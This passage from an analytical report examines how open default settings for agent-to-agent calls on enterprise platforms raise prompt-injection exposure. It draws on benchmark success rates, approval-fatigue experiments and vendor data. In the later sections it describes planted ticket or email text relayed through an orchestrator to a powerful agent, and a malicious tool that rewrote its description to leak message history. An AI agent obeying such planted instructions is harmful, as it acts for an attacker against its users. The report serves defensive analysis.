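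Other counts show how agents are set up but not who chose the settings. *The Agentic Pulse*, an undated report by Token Security, which sells agent security, covers chatbots that employees have connected to company systems or data, including Microsoft Copilot agents and custom GPTs from OpenAI. In the environments of Token Security's customers, 28.8% of these chatbots were open to the whole organisation, and 51% of the chatbots' actions in outside systems used credentials written into the configuration. The report gives no sample size. Copilot Studio agents start out unshared, so a maker who opens one to the whole company has changed the default to a less secure setting.

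AlgeriaTech reports that Opsin Labs, part of a company that sells AI governance software, studied production environments in eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026. Of the agents that someone had provisioned beyond the default settings, 60% had "allow-all" access. This suggests that people who go beyond the defaults often grant far more access than the job needs. AlgeriaTech's article doesn't give the share of agents that stayed at the defaults, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often people keep them.

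Many agents may have no one left to review their settings. Arrakis Security, another seller of agent security, examined thousands of agents in customers' production systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180, though some may have been waiting for a monthly or quarterly job. Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning a request could start the agent without proper checks. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, said that "in most companies nobody owns" an agent that has fallen out of use.

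Coding agents look somewhat better. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) checked 2,660 setups for two problems: permission to run a broad range of commands without asking, and outside tools with no fixed version, which can change without review. It found at least one of these problems in 409 setups (15.4%), so at least 84.6% had no broad advance permission. The counts changed when the researchers corrected how they interpreted one documented exception to the permission rules, which is a reason for caution about vendors' figures that nobody else can check.

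Surveys give more direct evidence about connections between agents, but they depend on what respondents know. A survey by the security vendor Gravitee found that 45.6% of organisations used shared API keys when their agents signed in to one another, and that 25.5% of deployed agents could create other agents and give them tasks. Neither figure shows what the initial settings were.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but this figure has the same problem. An Agentforce customer can do this by leaving the default settings for custom actions unchanged, while a ServiceNow customer has probably had to set a tool to run autonomously.

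### Multi-factor sign-in

Older enterprise software offers better comparisons, the clearest being multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Microsoft began offering it to organisations in 2014. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020) wrote for Microsoft's identity security team that, by the most optimistic measure, only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered it.

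In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on a package called "security defaults" for new tenants. It requires all users to register for multi-factor authentication and blocks older sign-in methods that don't support it. By January 2020, more than 60,000 new tenants had the package and over 5,000 others had turned it on. Only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access, which lets a company write more detailed sign-in rules. If "a few hundred" means 600, about 99% kept the default.

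The 9% counts users and the 99% counts tenants, so subtracting one from the other would be wrong. The new tenants had also been able to opt out for less than three months. But *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) later reported that the package was protecting more than 30 million organisations and that most had left it on. The protected organisations' rate of compromise was 80% below that of all tenants. Some of that gap may have other causes, since Microsoft didn't assign tenants to the package at random. New tenants may be smaller or have fewer forgotten accounts for attackers to try.

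Tenants from before October 2019 didn't get the new default, and many stayed as they were. Only 22% of customers of Microsoft's sign-in service used strong authentication in December 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Urges Organizations To Use MFA* (2022). When Microsoft extended the package to older tenants in 2022, it targeted those that hadn't changed any security settings since setting up the service. Weinert expected this to protect another 60 million accounts in these organisations, though he gave no total for comparison.

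In October 2024, Microsoft went beyond a default and began requiring MFA for several of its administration portals. It has since worked with customers to reduce the number of extensions.

### Storage and server credentials at Amazon

Amazon's S3 service stores files in "buckets", and a badly configured bucket can expose its files to anyone on the internet. Since April 2023, new buckets have blocked public access by default. The table combines figures from Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) and *State of Cloud Security* (2024). It also includes Microsoft's Azure storage, which has had a similar default for new storage accounts since November 2023.

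| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets open to the public | 2% | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| S3 buckets with public access blocked | – | 73% | 79% |
| Azure containers open to the public | – | 5% | 2.6% |

More S3 buckets had the public access block in 2024 than in 2023, but the share open to the public barely changed. The earlier fall from 2% to 1.5% might be due to the default, or to the sample growing from about 600 organisations to thousands. The share of Azure storage open to the public nearly halved.

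These percentages can improve even if no administrator does anything, because each new bucket has the block by default. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) notes that Amazon's default doesn't cover older buckets and reports that adoption of such blocks was levelling off. Datadog also attributes some of the increase at Amazon to wider awareness of the problem.

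In 2019, AWS released a safer version of its metadata service, which supplies credentials to software running on its servers. Customers had to enforce the new version themselves, and in September 2022 93% of servers still didn't. By September 2024, after AWS had made enforcement the default for a popular version of its Linux software, 32% of servers enforced it. The rate was 42% for servers launched in the previous two weeks and 10% for those more than a year old.

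Datadog also found that 70% of servers had used only the safer version in the previous two weeks, so their owners could have enforced it without breaking anything. Roughly 38% of all servers were in this group, but their owners had not enforced it.

### Office macros and ServiceNow's knowledge bases

In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. Macros are small programs inside documents, and attackers had long used them to install malware. Security companies then saw attackers move to other file types. This suggests attackers expected most offices to keep the block, but it doesn't show how many did. Some attackers switched after the announcement, before most users had the new default. Microsoft also paused the change for a few weeks in July 2022 after customers complained.

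ServiceNow customers provide a closer parallel. In September 2024, AppOmni reported that more than 1,000 ServiceNow instances could expose internal knowledge base articles to outsiders. According to Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces Configuration Flaw in ServiceNow SaaS Platform* (2024), these were 45% of the instances AppOmni tested, even though ServiceNow had made the necessary controls available in 2023.

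The 45% may include cases where someone changed a setting, since CRN's *5 Things To Know About ServiceNow Data Leak Discovery* reports that Costello attributed the exposures to mistakes in access controls as well as outdated configurations. Many organisations with several instances had made the same error in each. TechRepublic's *Misconfigured ServiceNow Knowledge Bases Expose Confidential Information* says they may have copied the settings from one instance to another or misunderstood how the controls worked. AppOmni sells products that find such errors, and its sample may not represent all ServiceNow customers.

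ServiceNow published instructions and contacted customers it thought were misconfigured. On 4 September it changed the settings itself wherever this was still necessary, according to Techzine. Presumably, some customers had not followed the instructions.

This was not the first warning. TechRepublic mentions a similar finding from 2020. *ServiceNow Vulnerability*, a note from the US health department, describes another exposure in October 2023 that one security company thought affected about 70% of instances.

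### Why defaults persist

Changing a default takes time and staff. Weinert wrote in 2020 that small businesses and individual developers look for the quickest way to get email or a first application working, and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". In 2022 he added that many companies have no IT team.

Many administrators also don't know that a setting exists. Weinert said this about Microsoft's sign-in protections, which the company had promoted for years, and Costello noted the same about the components that connect ServiceNow's agents.

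Administrators often have good reason to fear that changing a default will break something. The Register (2020) described Microsoft's security defaults as all or nothing and warned that ending older sign-in methods would break some applications. But the fear can persist after the reason for it is gone. Many servers using Amazon's metadata service were ready for the change, but their owners may not have known, because they had to check the logs to find out.

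On agent platforms, the person who could change a setting may not be an administrator, and administrators can't correct problems in agents they don't know about. According to Opsin Labs, employees without an engineering background build 67% of agents. *Securing Copilot Studio*, a guide by the security vendor Pluto Security, says the product leaves most security decisions to the makers of agents by default. Microsoft found that makers leave authentication off after testing, copy tool connections from one agent to another, and paste in sample web requests without reviewing them.

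A customer may also take a default as advice, reasonably assuming that the vendor knows the product best and has chosen a sensible value. Psychologists have studied this effect, mostly outside business software.

### What experiments on defaults show

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants, comparing people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option when it was the default.

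The results varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the reverse. I², the usual measure of disagreement between studies, was 98%, which means almost none of the variation came from chance differences between samples. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. One study also found that they worked less well when people distrusted whoever had set them.

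Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for the effect of defaults by having two people rate the design of each study. Defaults had a larger effect when they looked like a recommendation and when they felt like the status quo. How easy it was to opt out made no measurable difference, but few of the studies made opting out really difficult. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then later required a notarised statement. Splitting ServiceNow's agents into teams takes more effort than ticking a box but less than getting a statement notarised.

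Research on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, has a mixed reputation. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a different collection of studies and found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. That collection covered many kinds of nudges, and Jachimowicz and colleagues' check for publication bias suggested that, if anything, their collection was missing studies with larger effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages across such different studies are meaningless. With an I² of 98%, applying the 27 points to ServiceNow customers would certainly be unwise.

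Administrators differ from the people in these experiments in two ways, which have opposite effects. First, they can take days over a decision and ask colleagues. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults strongly influenced people who had to decide quickly, but had little or no effect on people who had longer. The vendor's choice may therefore have little influence on an administrator who reviews the settings. Second, many administrators never open the settings page, so the default stays in place, whereas participants in an experiment at least see the question. This may be why so few of Microsoft's new tenants opted out of its sign-in package, far fewer than the average experiment would suggest.

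### "No action is required"

Vendors can also discourage administrators from opening the settings page. When Microsoft announced the control that blocks maker credentials, it said the control would be off and that "no action is required". A month earlier, Microsoft had announced a preview of a feature that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials. Microsoft described that feature as enforcement, yet itelio's copy of the notice ends with the same sentence. The wording therefore looks like a standard phrase rather than a judgement about either control.

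Microsoft (2025) was a little more helpful in a notice about who may create links that share an Agent Builder agent with the whole company. It told administrators that existing behaviour stays the same by default and that no action is required "unless you want to customize sharing permissions". It then recommended that they review their sharing policies, but someone who stopped reading at "no action is required" would miss this.

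The phrase is accurate, because nothing stops working if the administrator ignores the notice. But administrators receive many such notices and have to decide quickly which ones matter, so they could easily take the phrase to mean that Microsoft considers the present setting safe. The experiments suggest that people are more likely to keep a default that appears to be recommended. No published test shows how many administrators would have turned on the control if the notice had urged them to. Microsoft could find out by sending two versions of its next notice.

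When Microsoft extended MFA to older tenants in 2022, it notified administrators by email and in its message centre, then showed them a prompt when they signed in. They could accept the change, postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out. The process took administrators little time but made the setting hard to overlook.

### Companies that do change their settings

Customers turn on some protections that are off by default. Amazon doesn't enable audit logs for its managed Kubernetes service, but Datadog found in 2024 that just over a quarter of these clusters lacked them, which means customers had enabled them on nearly three-quarters. In 2026 it found that 55% of organisations on AWS limited access to trusted accounts or networks, up from 40% a year earlier. These limits also have to be set up deliberately, and most organisations did so for individual resources. Only 2.3% used one of the two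 kinds of organisation-wide policy that can enforce the limits, and 0.4% used the other.

Cybersecurity Dive reports similar progress in data from the security company Tenable. More than eight in ten organisations on AWS had enabled an important identity-checking service. The share with at least one cloud server that was publicly exposed, critically vulnerable and highly privileged fell from 38% in the first half of 2024 to 29% in a period ending in March 2025. Datadog's and Tenable's figures probably make companies in general look better than they are, because organisations that pay for these firms' tools have already shown an interest in their settings.

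Companies also differ widely in ways that averages don't show. In Datadog's 2024 data on the metadata service, 23% of organisations enforced the safer version on every server and 22% on none. The generalisation that administrators rarely change defaults is therefore a poor description of the first group, though it fits the second.

Large companies often keep a hardening baseline, a list of settings that every system must have. Smaller ones may rely on a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs their IT. PPC Land's *47% of MSPs faced AI or Copilot data exposure* reports an Augmentt survey in which 77% of these providers were not fully confident that every client met the provider's own baseline, and 40% said settings had drifted over time. In a study by the software company Syskit, 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to Poireault's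 *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (2026).

Posture tools, which search a company's systems for risky settings, can find agents that no administrator knew about. Microsoft provides ready-made searches for Copilot Studio agents that are open to the whole organisation, require no sign-in, use the maker's credentials or belong to someone who has left. A security team that ran these searches every week would catch many of the problems that makers cause. But the searches cover ten common risks and not the switch that lets other agents connect, so a company could fix everything on Microsoft's list and still have that switch at its default setting on every agent.

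## How a default turns into exposure

An open default does harm only if an agent that reads hostile text can reach another agent that can do damage. The simple calculations below show how much an open default adds to this risk, first within one company and then across a vendor's customers. Numbers without a cited source are illustrative.

### One company with 40 agents

Suppose a company runs 40 agents. Ten read text from outside, such as emails and web forms, six others can change records or send email, and the remaining 24 do neither. In a real company, the first group may be larger than it looks. AppOmni considers an agent particularly susceptible if it reads any field filled in by someone other than its current user, including fields in a colleague's ticket.

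A dangerous pair is an agent that reads outside text and a powerful agent it can call. If every agent can call every other, the ten agents that read outside text and the six powerful agents form 10 × 6 = 60 dangerous pairs.

Now suppose the company divides its agents at random into eight teams of five and allows calls only within a team. Each reader has four teammates from the 39 other agents, so the chance that a particular powerful agent is among them is 4/39. On average, about 6 of the 60 dangerous pairs remain (60 × 4/39). Random division removes about 90% of them without anyone looking at what the agents do.

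Division by risk removes them all. The ten readers fill two teams, and the other 30 agents fill the remaining six.

ServiceNow automatically groups agents into teams by chat channel, which probably creates more exposure than randomly dividing them into teams of the same size. A company is likely to put an agent that reads tickets in the same channel as one that edits them, because both serve the same staff.

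Complete separation also prevents useful work, such as a help-desk agent passing an address change to a records agent. If the company needs five such connections, it can allow only those five and accept five dangerous pairs that it knows about.

With an open default, the number of dangerous pairs also grows as the company adds agents, even if nobody changes a setting. One more reader adds six pairs. If the company doubles every group, it has 20 readers, 12 powerful agents and 240 dangerous pairs, four times as many as before.

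### Chains through a third agent

Suppose a security team blocks the connections between the 60 dangerous pairs and leaves everything else open. A reader can no longer call a powerful agent directly, but it can call any of the 24 harmless agents, and each of those can call all six powerful ones. All 10 readers can therefore still reach every powerful agent, through a total of 10 × 24 × 6 = 1,440 routes with one intermediary.

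A one-level limit, which stops an agent that another agent has called from calling a third, removes all 1,440. Salesforce applies this limit to delegation between orgs, and Copilot Studio has a similar restriction on connected agents. Anand and colleagues also count "mesh orchestration" and too many layers of delegation among the fastest ways to lose oversight of a large system.

The one-level limit doesn't stop text from travelling back to the caller. Suppose one of the 24 harmless agents is an orchestrator that can call all the others. It asks a reader to summarise an email, and the summary repeats instructions planted in the email. The orchestrator then calls a powerful agent. Neither call breaks the limit, because the orchestrator made both. A company should therefore treat an orchestrator as a reader of outside text if any agent it calls is one.

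### A vendor's customers

Suppose 90% of a vendor's customers never look at the settings for contact between agents. If the default is open, at least 90% of customers will allow such contact, since some of the other 10% may look at the settings and keep the default. At most 10% will allow it if the default is closed.

Suppose the vendor instead keeps the open default and runs an information campaign that doubles the share of customers who act, from 10% to 20%. At least 80% of customers are still open. If every open company has the 60 dangerous pairs from the example and every closed one has none, the campaign reduces the average number of dangerous pairs per company from 54 to 48, while changing the default reduces it to 6.

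This calculation assumes that customers are equally likely to change either default, which is a serious weakness. Customers who need agents to work together will notice if that feature is off and turn it on, while those who don't need it have no similar reason to notice that it is on. The share who change the setting therefore depends on whether the feature is on or off by default and on how many customers need it.

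The next table allows for this. It assumes that 90% of customers who need the feature switch it on if it is off, and that 10% of those who don't need it switch it off if it is on. Everyone else keeps the default setting.

| Customers who need the feature | Open under an open default | Open under a closed default |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 80% | 98% | 72% |

The objection is therefore strong for a popular feature. If 80% of customers need it, a closed default reduces the share of open companies by only 26 percentage points. Customers who get nothing from the feature account for 18 of those points. The other 8 come from customers who would have benefited but never switched it on, which is a real drawback of the closed default.

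Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the objection. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had bypassed these prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These developers were changing their own settings, which is easier than getting an administrator to do it. Still, assuming that 90% of people leave a default alone would be badly wrong when the default keeps interrupting them.

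A closed default can greatly reduce exposure even when most customers need the feature, if they can open one connection at a time, as in Agentforce. Under the open default, customers would average 59 dangerous pairs. Under a closed default with a single switch for the whole company, the 72% in the last row who need the feature would each have 60, for an average of 43 across all customers. If they had to connect agents individually and each made five dangerous connections, the average would be 3.6.

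### Identity and tools

The harm a dangerous pair can do is limited by the called agent's permissions and tools. Suppose four of the six powerful agents run as the user and two have their own accounts with broad rights. If a junior employee starts the conversation, planted text can trigger actions the employee isn't allowed to take through only 10 × 2 = 20 pairs. If an administrator starts it, the called agent has high privileges in all 60 pairs. A company can therefore reduce its exposure without changing any connections by having administrators use ordinary accounts when they ask agents to sort tickets.

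The six powerful agents also differ in how much harm they can do. An agent that updates a ticket's category can cause a nuisance, whereas one that assigns roles can give an attacker lasting control. If only one of the six can assign roles, the ten pairs that include it matter much more than the rest of the 60, and removing its role-assignment tool or hiding the agent deals with all ten.

### How often planted text works

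Current models ignore most planted instructions. In a public contest held by researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI, several AI developers and two government institutes, participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models.

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks from such contests, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In tasks where the agent used tools, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a new attack may still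 succeed.

Attack success rates were higher in security vendor PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which plants attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The average for the first 21 models tested was 34.9%, and the highest rate was 91.4%, for Grok 4.5.

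The measured rate can depend as much on the test as on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests of planted text, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The model's rate was 33.3% in PromptArmor's benchmark. In tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, it was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked the model's actions. The tests used different attacks and tasks, and each publisher had a commercial interest in the result.

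These figures therefore don't give a breach rate for a ServiceNow or Copilot Studio customer. The customer's platform may also use a different model. ServiceNow's default for the Orchestrator on Azure OpenAI is GPT-5.4, which isn't on PromptArmor's list. The tests mainly measure whether an agent obeys instructions in text it has read. An attack through a second agent also needs that agent to cooperate, which could make success less likely, though the second agent may well treat the request as authorized.

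A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. At 1% per ticket, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts seem to fall slightly short of independence. In Anthropic's results, 0.4% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. That would imply a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 4.8%. The security team is also more likely to notice someone who files 100 strange tickets.

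### What habitual approval does to a supervised default

Supervised tools stop an attack only if the person approving the action reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That number alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. A more informative experiment replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid professional testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

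If ServiceNow administrators caught attacks at the testers' average rate, a supervised default would stop about 14 of every 100 attacks that reached an approval prompt. After a long series of prompts, it would stop about 5 of every 100. AppOmni, however, assumes in its advice that a person who sees an unexpected change will usually stop it.

Administrators may well do better than the testers, who had less to lose because they worked in a practice environment. An unexpected request to make a stranger an administrator may also stand out more than a dangerous command among dozens of technical ones. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people did. But even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands, so it would be unwise to rely on approval alone.

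Fewer prompts would probably help. A company could supervise the tool that assigns roles and let the one that looks up opening hours run autonomously. It may also help to ask users to approve larger decisions instead of individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully. For delegation, a platform could ask once, at the handover, and show which agent would call which, and why.

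Software can also review actions. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. In a separate test with attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default in Claude Code, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. These results are for a coding tool, so a vendor would have to test a similar check on requests between business agents before relying on it.

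Approval can fail to protect even a careful user. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A malicious tool was first described as a source of random facts. It later changed its own description so that the agent used a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved to send the user's message history to an attacker. To the user, the assistant appeared to be sending an ordinary message.

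### The factors together

The effects of these factors multiply. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive one ticket with planted instructions, and 90% of them have kept an open default. The model follows the instructions at 5% of those 900 companies, or 45. At about 22 of the 45, the user's rights and the agents' tools are powerful enough to cause serious harm. If people supervise the tools and catch 13.6% of the attacks, about 19 companies suffer harm. If the default were closed and only 100 companies had opened it, about 2 would suffer harm.

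A model that was ten times harder to fool would reduce the harm under both defaults, cutting the 19 to about 2 and the 2 to about 0.2, but the open default would still be about nine times as harmful. If half of all customers needed the feature, as in the middle row of the table, the open default would be only about twice as harmful.

Real companies won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because the factors are connected. A company that has never opened the settings page is probably also more likely to have agents with broad permissions that it has forgotten about. Attackers can also look for companies where an attack is most likely to work. Both make the worst cases more common than you would expect from the averages.

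### Incidents and demonstrations

The best-documented attacks between agents on these platforms are demonstrations that AppOmni, Zenity Labs and Unit 42 ran on their own set-ups. They prove that an attack was possible with particular settings, but they can't show how often criminals have tried such attacks or succeeded.

Some apparent incidents need the same caution. The news reports that hackers were exploiting Copilot Studio's connected agents were based on a demonstration by Zenity Labs. The OECD's incident database lists the privilege escalation in Google's development kit, but an entry doesn't establish that a criminal attacked a company, because the database also lists PipeLeak, which security researchers found. In January 2026, the US government found no exploitation of ServiceNow's impersonation flaw, but that finding doesn't cover other flaws or later exploitation.

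The evidence of real attempts at prompt injection in general is better. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with such injections. Check Point counted detections, which may not have been successful attacks, and neither report shows that one agent recruited another. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July.

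Attacks between agents would also be easy to miss, because the logs can look normal. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. If a request to sort tickets ended with someone receiving the administrator role, for example, a security team would know to investigate. To make that comparison, the team needs a record that connects the first agent's task to the second agent's actions.
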